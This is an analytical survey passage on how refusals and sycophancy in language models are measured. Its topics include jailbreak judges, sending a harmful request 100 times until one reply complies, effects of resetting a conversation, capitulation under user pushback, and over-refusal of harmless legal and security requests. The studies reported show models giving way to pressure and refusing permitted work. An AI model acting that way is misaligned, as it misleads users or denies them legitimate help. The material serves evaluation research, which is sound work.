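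Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 730 replies from two collections. The best, JADES, divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It matched the human verdict on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes. The developers of JADES assembled the first collection, which might have favoured it, but it also came first on the second.

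When successes are rare, a judge can be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the successes it reports. On the second collection, a judge from the JailbreakBench test suite was right about 85.5% of replies, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely, because the formula for repeated tries applies to the judge as well as to the model. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance has a 39.5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 replies. A researcher who counts a request as a failure after any one compliance would then report failures on about 40% of requests, even if the model refused every time. Nguyen and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, with an invented error rate. In practice, errors may add up more slowly, because a judge may rarely misjudge plain refusals or may repeat the same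 mistake on similar replies.

Judges can also miss compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models label the same replies using the same instructions. In one set of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B to jailbreak prompts, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B identified none of these. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals, which are easy to recognise.

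Llama 3.1 8B classified 96 of the 128 as evasive and the other 32 as refusals. Bin Safi attributes this to the prompts, many of which presented a harmful request as fiction or history, and says small judges react to this style and overlook the harmful content. The reference judge may have missed some compliance too. On a sample of the replies, human annotators' labels implied a compliance rate of about 28%, compared with 15% for the reference judge. When two annotators read the same reply, they disagreed about a fifth of the time, so no set of labels is a perfect standard.

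Missed compliances do less damage than false alarms in a long run of tries. If *p* is 0.01 and the judge catches only half of the compliances, the chance of recording at least one in 90 tries falls from 60% to 36%, but with more tries the judge will probably still record one. A judge that raises false alarms will eventually report a weakness in a model that has none.

### Fifty requests, a hundred times each

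Nguyen and colleagues' resampling experiment shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the judge. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 100 times. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They counted a request as a failure if the procedure found a reply among the 100 that complied with the request.

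| How the replies were judged | Requests counted as failures |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, scoring refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal reading by an author | about 42% |

When the researchers sent each request only once, they counted no failures with any of the three automated methods. Asking 100 times made a large difference by any measure, but the 100% figure is badly misleading because it means only that every request received at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

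The researchers suggest that the results point to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". On this view, training made harmful replies less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis about behaviour, not evidence about what knowledge remains in the weights. They also say that extra sampling may mainly produce more incoherent replies, some of which pass the judge.

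That second possibility would be hard to dismiss without the manual reading. A judge that wrongly flagged just 0.7% of refusals would, if it checked all 100 replies to each request, report failures on half the requests even if every reply was a refusal. The manual reading makes this less likely, because it gave a similar total and the reader mostly agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases that judge had counted as successes. But the reader relied on subjective judgment, with no formal labelling procedure, so 42% is a rough estimate.

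Suppose 42% is right. If all 50 requests had the same compliance probability, it would be about 0.5%, so the model would refuse each request about 199 times in 200. The same total could also come from 21 requests with a higher probability and 29 with a probability of zero. The model complied with none of the 50 requests when each was tried once, which suggests that not many of them had a very high probability.

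"Suppression" fairly describes either pattern, and it matters a great deal for security because anyone can automate 100 tries. It is weaker evidence about values, as the case of the forgetful archivist showed. A model that samples its replies can rule out an answer completely only if the settings discard some of the tokens needed to write it. Ollama's settings discarded unlikely tokens at each step, so under those settings some of the 29 requests may have had no chance of a harmful reply.

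### How many replies a test needs

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request for a safety test, and ten or more for decisions about deploying a model. This advice is based on small samples drawn from Llama 3.1's 20 replies to each request. The most common label in the sample matched the most common label overall for 92.5% of requests with one reply, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. A single reply matched the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% of the time at 1.0.

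Those numbers are enough for a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but finding rare compliance takes far more replies. If a model complies 5% of the time, three replies will miss it in 86% of tests, and the majority label will be "refusal" however many replies the tester collects. If it complies 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliance. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a compliance probability of almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

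Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate changed little after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. That is a sensible number for measuring failures that happen several times in a hundred replies, but too few to rule out rarer ones.

Larsen's results on persistence need similar care. Across the four models, at least one of the 20 replies complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of a model and a request. Among those 454, the median expected wait for a compliant reply was two tries. That corresponds to a compliance probability of one half, so in the typical case the model was not firmly refusing. Combinations with a compliance probability of 1% would mostly be among the other 3,050, because all 20 replies would usually be refusals.

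### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from small models, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Larsen warns that larger or commercial models may be more or less stable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) collected five replies to each of 141 biology prompts from 19 mostly leading models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. But a refusal rate alone doesn't show how stable a model's refusals are, because a rate of 50% could mean that the model always refused half the prompts or that it refused every prompt half the time.

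*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports data on flips in commercial models at their default settings. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. Whenever a model refused a prompt from outside the plainly harmful group, Jordan sent the prompt four more times, each in a new conversation. An outcome was mixed if two judges agreed that at least one of the four replies was a refusal and at least one was not.

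| Model | Refused prompts sent again | Mixed outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 30 | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 144 | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 568 | 9 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 75 | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 105 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 37 | 9.4% |

Jordan gives a slightly higher range of 1.9% to 15.0%, apparently because it leaves out prompts on which the judges agreed too rarely. Either way, most refusals did not turn into a mixture of answers when Jordan repeated the prompts. This is notable because harmless or merely controversial prompts like these should include more close calls than plainly harmful requests.

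But four replies will miss many flips. If a model complies 5% of the time, there is only a 19% chance that it will comply in any of the four. The count also leaves out prompts that the model refused at first and then answered all four times. And a reply that was not a refusal might be only a partial answer or a request for more information. The shares therefore cannot be compared directly with Larsen's, which come from 20 replies to harmful requests.

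The judges seem to have been reasonably accurate. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal or partial refusal and Jordan labelled it compliance.

GPT-5.6 sol's figure may be low partly because its replies vary so little. In another of Jordan's experiments, 23.3% of pairs of its replies to the same context matched exactly, compared with under 0.7% for the Claude and Gemini models. An attacker who asks such a model 100 times gets fewer than 100 different replies.

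That experiment used 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a real institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Jordan selected questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, then asked each one ten more times. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7% and GPT-5.6 sol 58.8%. GPT-5.6 sol's average combines 26 questions that it answered every time with 34 that it must have answered about 27% of the time on average. Like the copyright requests, these questions are plausibly borderline.

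Jordan did not resend the 601 plainly harmful prompts, so the results don't show how often leading models flip on requests with the strongest grounds for refusal. Measuring that is harder than it was for Llama 2, because many refusals now come from a filter instead of the model's own sampled text. Jordan recorded these blocks separately, and they made up about half of Opus 5's refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from RareBench, a test on rare diseases, and every refusal was a block with no text. A block that recurs on every try shows that the filter is consistent, but not whether the model would have refused.

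## Pressure within a conversation and the effect of starting again

Resampling repeats the same context, but a reset in the middle of a long conversation can change it drastically. The new conversation lacks the user's stated opinions and objections, as well as the model's own earlier replies. Any of these may have made the model more or less likely to refuse, so starting again can remove a refusal or restore one that the model had gradually given up.

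### How earlier answers carry forward

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether one refusal makes the next more likely. They gave three open models a series of harmful or sensitive requests from two test sets, placing similar requests next to each other. The models refused about 90% of the time after refusing the previous request, but only 30% to 33% of the time after complying with it.

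Most of that gap of almost 60 points probably comes from the similarity between neighbouring requests rather than from the conversation history. Even a model that couldn't see its earlier replies would tend to refuse both or neither of two similar requests. When the researchers shuffled the requests, the pattern largely disappeared. They conclude that history matters less when the topic keeps changing, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring requests.

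Simhi and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, which compared responses to the same final request with and without a refusal just before it. They tested only Llama 3.1 8B, using requests that it had sometimes refused and sometimes not. A preceding refusal raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points on one test set and 5 on the other. Earlier answers do seem to affect later ones, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

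An earlier refusal makes some models more likely to comply. Jordan put the 60 opinion questions about institutions to nine models, sometimes after other exchanges. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject raised compliance by 16.8 points for Opus 5 and 10.7 for Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points for five other models. Answering a harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, the reverse of what we would expect if models simply continued as they began. The questions are all of one narrow kind, so these increases and decreases may not hold for other requests, but the effect of a reset clearly depends on both the model and what the reset deletes.

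### When starting again removes a refusal

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports about AI assistants, many of which describe an assistant using earlier exchanges against a current request. In one report, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, pointed out that several had also been "final" attempts, and declined to help with what it called procrastination. A new conversation would not contain that history, so the assistant would have no basis for this refusal.

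In another report, an engineering student wanted help choosing electrical components for an aerospace project. The assistant declined on safety grounds while the student was logged in, then gave detailed help in a signed-out session. Yang says this comparison can't show whether the account's history caused the refusal. The two sessions may have used different models or settings, and a borderline request can easily be refused once and answered once by chance. Yang also chose these reports from thousands of search results, so they illustrate the behaviour without showing how common it is.

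Starting a new conversation sometimes removes a good reason to refuse. Suppose someone describes wanting to hurt a former partner, then asks how to find out where a person works. The same question looks ordinary in a new conversation without the threat. A model with a stable aim of preventing harm should respond differently in the two cases, so refusing only in the first is not evidence that it lacks that aim.

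OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to preserve this kind of caution. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rates, so how many failures remain is unclear.

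### When starting again restores a refusal

Long conversations can also weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. If the person repeated the first statement in a new conversation, the context would be short again, which is where the safeguards work best. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

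In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports separate tests for single messages and longer conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Appropriate replies to a single message with clear risk | Appropriate behaviour in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the longer test also covers things like whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. But the three models score almost the same on single messages and differ by up to 30 points in longer conversations, so testing only single messages would have missed most of the difference between them.

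Anthropic also tested whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which older models had handled badly, as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving, because the model tends to stay consistent with those earlier replies, which a reset would remove.

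Recovery was much rarer in a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic didn't limit this test to conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes the low scores to a trade-off with warmth. Its training had encouraged Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and testers sometimes found this excessive.

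Something other than length may weaken a model's safeguards in a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply doesn't guarantee safe replies later if someone keeps pursuing a harmful aim, but it doesn't attribute the decline to length alone. A longer conversation also contains more pressure and more of the model's own replies.

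The form of the first refusal may matter too. In role-play tests, *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models* found that explicit rebuttals prevented undesired behaviour in later turns better than polite refusals did. This may be because a rebuttal, unlike a bare apology, gives the model a reason to build on in later replies.

A new conversation may still carry over the user's opinions if the service has a memory feature. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Of the kinds of context tested, stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models can mirror strong beliefs stored in memory even when nobody expresses them in the current conversation. *Recalling Too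 Well* (2026) found that memory systems may increase sycophancy from one session to the next. Switching memory off before a reset therefore helps remove the influence of earlier conversations.

### Correction and capitulation

A model is sometimes right to change its answer after an objection, such as when a user points out that it forgot to carry a digit. Capitulation means giving up a stated position under pressure, without new evidence or argument. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, including justified corrections. The same distinction applies when a model drops a refusal.

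An objection with no argument can be weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and users object to 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 69%. The model should check its work but usually keep its answer if it finds no error. Repeating the objection adds little evidence, because mistaken users can repeat themselves as easily as correct ones. When a model has refused a request, insistence is even weaker evidence of a mistake, because people with good and bad purposes both want the help.

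Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for advice about their lives. An automated grader found it in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. The pushback may not have caused the whole difference. People may push back more when they feel strongly and tell only their own side, which could invite flattery even without pushback. One of the grading criteria was also whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which it could fail only if the user challenged it.

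### Three controlled studies of pushback

Three studies from 2026 applied the pressure themselves, which makes its effects easier to isolate.

In *Beyond Social Pressure* (April 2026), Au and Noronha challenged models' positions with philosophical arguments. Their 90 questions cover facts, ethics, safety, social norms and how models describe themselves. One asks whether it is reasonable to treat avoiding harm as a stable value that applies however someone frames a request. The challenge uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that such a commitment is only a story constructed after the fact, then asks whether this changes the model's position.

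Another model, GPT-4o, compared each challenged reply with the same model's unchallenged one. By GPT-4o's count, the share of questions on which models gave way at least partly ranged from 23.3% for Nemotron 3 Super 120B to 86.7% for Ministral 8B. Full reversals were much rarer, at 1.1% to 12.2%.

The higher figures overstate capitulation, because the scoring counts added hedging together with changes of position. A thoughtful person could admit that Dennett raises a real difficulty and still intend to avoid harm. It is also hard to judge whether a model has held its position. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on this 77.6% of the time, and with each other on only 70% of a smaller sample.

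*Talked Out of the Truth*, the August study by Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), uses questions with clearer right answers. The researchers asked five models about images of clocks, pathology samples, maths problems and scenes that might prompt racial stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then asked them again with a user message that favoured a wrong answer.

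| How the user supports the wrong answer | Average share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| States it flatly | 57.9% |
| Claims authority | 45.1% |
| Says that other people agree | 39.8% |
| Presents it as a personal belief | 30.2% |
| Expresses strong confidence in it | 24.0% |

A flat statement works better than an expression of strong confidence, possibly because models treat a flat statement as part of the information supplied with the question, while "I'm certain" marks it as someone's opinion. The study didn't test this explanation.

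Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight small Qwen and Llama models on trivia questions in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026). After each answer, the user expressed plain doubt, cited an expert, expressed distress or disappointment, or appealed to what other people thought. Depending on the model, 15.1% to 44.2% of correct answers became wrong. Running a model at lower numerical precision also changed about one verdict in ten.

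### The kind of pressure and its wording

All three studies checked whether their results depended on the exact words of the challenge. Islam and colleagues wrote three more wordings of each kind of pressure and ran them on part of their test. Results varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of giving way and the chance of holding firm).

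The kind of pressure therefore mattered more than the wording, which still had almost half as much effect. Flat statements and claims of authority kept their places at the top of the ranking. Among the other three kinds, the researchers found a reliable difference only between appeals to other people and statements of belief.

Au and Noronha found only moderate agreement between wordings. They gave four models three versions of each challenge and checked whether a model held its position against all three or gave way to all three. After a single challenge, the three outcomes matched for 57% to 65% of questions, compared with about 32% to 46% if the outcomes were independent of one another. Across all their comparisons, the match rate ranged from 48% to 72%. Some of the mismatches are probably the judge's mistakes.

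An apparent finding can also result from the particular wording tested. In earlier work, Aamir and Bin Adil used one sentence for each kind of pushback and found that emotional appeals destabilized Llama 3.2 1B far more than plain doubt did. When they tested five wordings of each, they found no reliable difference.

### Replies that only look like giving way

Aamir and Bin Adil separated two outcomes that other studies often combine. A model may replace its correct answer with a wrong one, or it may stop giving any answer, which they call abandonment. Their original wordings produced abandonment in 0.9% of replies, while three of the four new wordings produced it in 25% to 30%.

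The researchers attributed the difference to the three new wordings, which only objected and did not ask the model to reconsider or double-check, as the original wordings had. Models often responded to the objection itself. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. A judge looking for an answer to the trivia question would find none, although the model had never withdrawn its first answer.

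On a second check, between 50% and 99% of each model's apparent abandonments were rejections of the premise like this one. The missing request is a convincing explanation, but the researchers arrived at it by reading replies after the experiment and did not test it separately.

Counting wrong answers and abandonment together can reverse a conclusion. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, plain doubt produced more wrong answers than emotional appeals did. Emotional appeals looked worse when the researchers also counted abandonment, though this difference could have been due to chance.

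Pushback can correct answers as well as damage them. In the smallest Qwen model, it turned 17.9% of right answers wrong and only 3.6% of wrong answers right. In the largest, with 14 billion parameters, it turned 15.1% of right answers wrong and 22.9% of wrong answers right. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that by 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking a model to double-check itself is roughly neutral.

That conclusion seems too generous, because equal rates don't mean equal numbers of answers. If the largest Qwen model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, pushback at these rates would make about 12 of them wrong and correct about 5 of the other 20. Pushback would improve accuracy only if the model started with fewer than about 60 right.

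The repair rates also come from an unusual sample. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly according to a simple text match, then had a judge regrade the answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 381 questions passed the match and the judge accepted 345, so the "wrong" first answers came from the 36 cases where the two methods disagreed. The judge sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, so in some apparent repairs the first answer may already have been correct.

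### Whether a written answer holds

If models tend to continue their earlier answers, a model that has already stated a position should be less likely to change it under pressure. Islam and colleagues tested this by applying the pressure either with the question or after the model had answered.

| Model | Gave way when pressure came with the question | Gave way when pressure came after an answer |
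|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Grok was much less likely to give way after it had already answered, but Claude and Gemini were more likely to. One possible reason is that some models treat a challenge to their answer as a correction, and may be more inclined to accept corrections than to defend what they wrote.

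Au and Noronha found a similar split. Their short test posed a single challenge with no earlier answer in the context. In the long test, the model stated its position and then faced two philosophical challenges in turn. Three of the four models ended up closer to their original position in the long test. Mistral Small 3.1 gave way on 66.0% of questions in the short test and 20.8% in the long one. Nemotron, the steadiest model in the short test, gave way more often in the long one, rising from 23.6% to 42.6%. A reset would thus make some models less stable and others more so.

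### Which answer is the model's view

When a model's first answer differs from the one it gives under pressure, the first may be its real view, since nobody was pushing for it. An experiment by Islam and colleagues seems to support this. They took questions on which a model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one under all five kinds of pressure. They then replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, leaving the user's message in place. This corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on maths problems and 31.4% on pathology images.

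The model itself produced the restored reasoning, so the pressure evidently hadn't destroyed its ability to answer. But that reasoning also contained most of the solution, and a model will often follow whatever reasoning is in its context. The experiment shows that the answer depends heavily on the reasoning before it, especially in maths, but not that the unpressured reasoning was the model's true view and the pressured reasoning an imitation.

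A later answer can also be better informed than the first. If a model refuses to test some code only because it wrongly assumes the code belongs to a stranger, the answer it gives after the user explains that they own the code deserves more weight.

Refusals to give an opinion are harder to interpret. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when users asked directly for its opinion, but in no more than 1% when they argued for a view. The argument might have drawn out an opinion the model was withholding, or the model might have produced one to suit the user. The study found high rates of sycophancy when users argued, which suggests that the second often happened.

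When a user has offered new facts or arguments, a tester could separate their effect from that of the pressure. The tester would start a new conversation, state the new material once, without insistence or any sign of what the user hopes to hear, and sample many replies. If most replies match the model's later answer in the original conversation, the new material probably changed its position, and there is more reason to trust that answer. There is more reason to trust the first answer if most replies match it instead, because the change then probably came from the user's persistence or the accumulated conversation.

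This test gives no basis for choosing between two answers when nothing relevant has changed, as when Jordan's models became less willing to give an opinion after answering a harmless factual question. In such cases, neither answer corrects the other. It is more accurate to say that the model's refusal probability differs between the two contexts than to pick one answer as its view.

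## The same request in other words

Rewording a request can leave the rest of the context unchanged, but resetting a conversation partway through always changes it. If a model refuses one version of a request and reliably answers another with no relevant differences, the refusal probably depended on a shallow feature or the request was a close call. However, it is hard to make sure that two versions have no relevant differences.

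### What a fair rewording keeps the same

A fair rewording asks for the same thing, so any reply that would satisfy one version would also satisfy the other. It gives the model the same evidence about who is asking and why, and leaves the rest of the context unchanged.

A blunt version and a polite version of a request normally pass this test. "Give me a lentil soup recipe" and "Could I please have a lentil soup recipe?" call for the same recipe, and anyone can type "please", whatever their intentions. Hostility is different, because someone who asks about a neighbour's daily routine and insults the neighbour in the same message gives the model evidence about intent that a neutral version leaves out.

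Two results, neither of them about refusals, suggest that tone matters little on ordinary questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite with very rude prompts in three models and found small differences in accuracy, most of them not statistically significant. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that politeness improved answers by up to 11%, but not consistently across models and languages.

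A question and a command can ask for the same thing, as "How do vaccines work?" and "Explain how vaccines work" do, but "Write a leaflet on how vaccines work" asks for a document that someone could hand out. If the subject were dangerous, a model might reasonably explain it and decline to write the leaflet. Even when the task is the same, phrasing can affect whether a model refuses. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) found that one small model refused 25 of 100 harmless but risky-looking prompts when they were commands and 8 to 17 when they were questions. But in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests harmful requests, six of eight models complied slightly less often when the request was a question.

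Adding a profession to the request fails the test because "I'm a nurse," like the remark about keys locked in a car, is new evidence about why someone is asking.

Paraphrases can also change a request by accident, as when Aamir and Bin Adil dropped the invitation to reconsider from some of their challenges. Because they had committed to their wordings in advance, they kept the flawed ones after seeing the results and regraded the replies instead. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows how to screen for such accidents beforehand. Two judges checked whether each paraphrase kept the same meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording, and the researchers discarded any that either judge faulted. With the 262 prompts that passed, they found no reliable shift in four models' choices, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first.

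A language model may refuse to paraphrase harmful requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) avoided this problem by running each request through a translation program, into a language such as Japanese or Finnish and back. A separate check compared the result with the original, because translation can also change a request's meaning.

Even when a paraphrase is fair, its effect should be compared with how much a model's replies vary when the wording stays the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three leading models on clinical decisions. When the researchers repeated a case word for word, 3% of replies departed from the model's usual choice. With paraphrases, the figure stayed below 9% at every degree of rewording, which was not statistically distinguishable from 3%. The researchers also included versions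 that reversed the patient's wishes, which should change the decision. Without these versions, a model that ignored the patient's wishes altogether would look consistent.

### When a user adds a profession

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested how models respond when told that the user works in law. They took 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and sent them to four small models at temperature zero. Some versions began by saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court.

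Three of the four models refused significantly more often with the introduction. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without it and barely changed when it was added. The phrasing of the introduction made no significant difference, so the models were apparently responding to the claim it made.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, asking the models to extract key information. The supreme-court introduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus 8B's refusal rate rose most in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%.

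Even if attackers claim to be professionals more often than honest users do, that justifies more caution only when a liar could gain something dangerous. These requests were harmless, so falsely claiming to be a lawyer would only get someone a summary of a published judgment. The dependence on language is also hard to justify, because a Swiss lawyer who writes in English is no more suspicious than one who writes in German.

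*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the student was on the defending team. With the mention removed, they refused 13.7% of requests for the same tasks. The paper describes rewriting the refused prompts. If only those were sent again, part of the drop could be due to chance.

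The same models refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups were different requests rather than rewordings of the same ones, and those with the alarming words may have asked for riskier work. Keywords also seem to explain only part of the refusals. A predictor of refusals that used only these words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings, scored 0.83.

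Training may teach models to associate refusal with whole harmless phrases, not just single keywords. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and treated the remaining wording as possible triggers. Harmless requests that the tested models refused were closer to this wording in the models' internal representations than those they answered. A harmless rewording could therefore cause a refusal if it brings a request closer to the phrasing of harmful training examples.

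### How ParaGuard scores a contradiction

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) is the most detailed study of over-refusal across paraphrases. It used 2,000 seed prompts from three public test sets and five generated paraphrases of each. The paraphrases replaced individual words, changed the level of formality, made a loaded keyword milder or harsher, or rewrote the sentence more freely.

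Each paraphrase had to pass three filters. Its embedding needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the seed's, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Its character overlap with the seed could not exceed 0.90, which ruled out trivial edits. A combined risk score from three automatic classifiers had to fall between 0.30 and 0.70. The resulting set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts.

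The researchers placed every prompt inside a fixed safety instruction and sent it to nine models at temperature zero. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an expression such as "sorry" or "not allowed". For each refused prompt, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings.

In their definition, a model contradicts itself on an accepted prompt *a* and a refused prompt *r* when

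*g*(*a*) = accept, *g*(*r*) = refuse, and sim(*a*, *r*) > θ,

where *g* is the model's decision, sim is cosine similarity and θ is a chosen threshold. They grade each pair with a weighted sum:

score(*a*, *r*) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the model's representations of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is according to the model. The contrast is the difference between the two prompts' perplexities, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

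A refused prompt's score is the average over its five neighbours, and the study summarises these scores with three measures. The Confusion Index is the mean score. The Confusion Rate is the share of scores that reach 0.75, a level the researchers call severe. Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they vary between refusals.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
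|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one has a much less stable boundary between refusing and complying. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B are the clearest example. Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen 500, but about 204 of Mistral's refusals count as severe contradictions, compared with 2 of Qwen's.

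### Whether Mistral really contradicts itself more

The hundredfold difference comes largely from the choice of cut-off. The two models' average scores are only 0.067 apart, but the cut-off of 0.75 is slightly above Mistral's average and far into the upper tail of Qwen's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, moving the cut-off to 0.70 would put about 83% of Mistral's refusals and 19% of Qwen's above it, so Mistral's share would be about four times Qwen's.

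A high score also probably does not mean a worse contradiction. All three components grow as the two prompts become more different to the model, so two identical prompts with opposite outcomes would score zero, even though they would be the plainest contradiction. A high score might instead help explain why the model treated the prompts differently. The components also come from each model's own representations and probabilities, which need not share a common scale across models, so part of the gap between Mistral and Qwen may be unrelated to refusals.

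The neighbours may not be paraphrases. The search covers every accepted prompt in the set, not just versions of the same seed, and the published procedure takes the nearest five even if they aren't very similar. Even among versions of one seed, a similarity of 0.60 is a loose threshold. Two sentences on the same topic can easily reach it while asking for different things, and making a keyword harsher may change what a prompt asks for.

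Keyword detection also makes errors, since it would count a helpful reply about what a landlord is "not allowed" to do as a refusal. In *SORRY-Bench*, keyword matching scored 37 for agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Small models trained for the task scored about 81. When a measured refusal rate is as low as 5%, false alarms could make up a large part of it.

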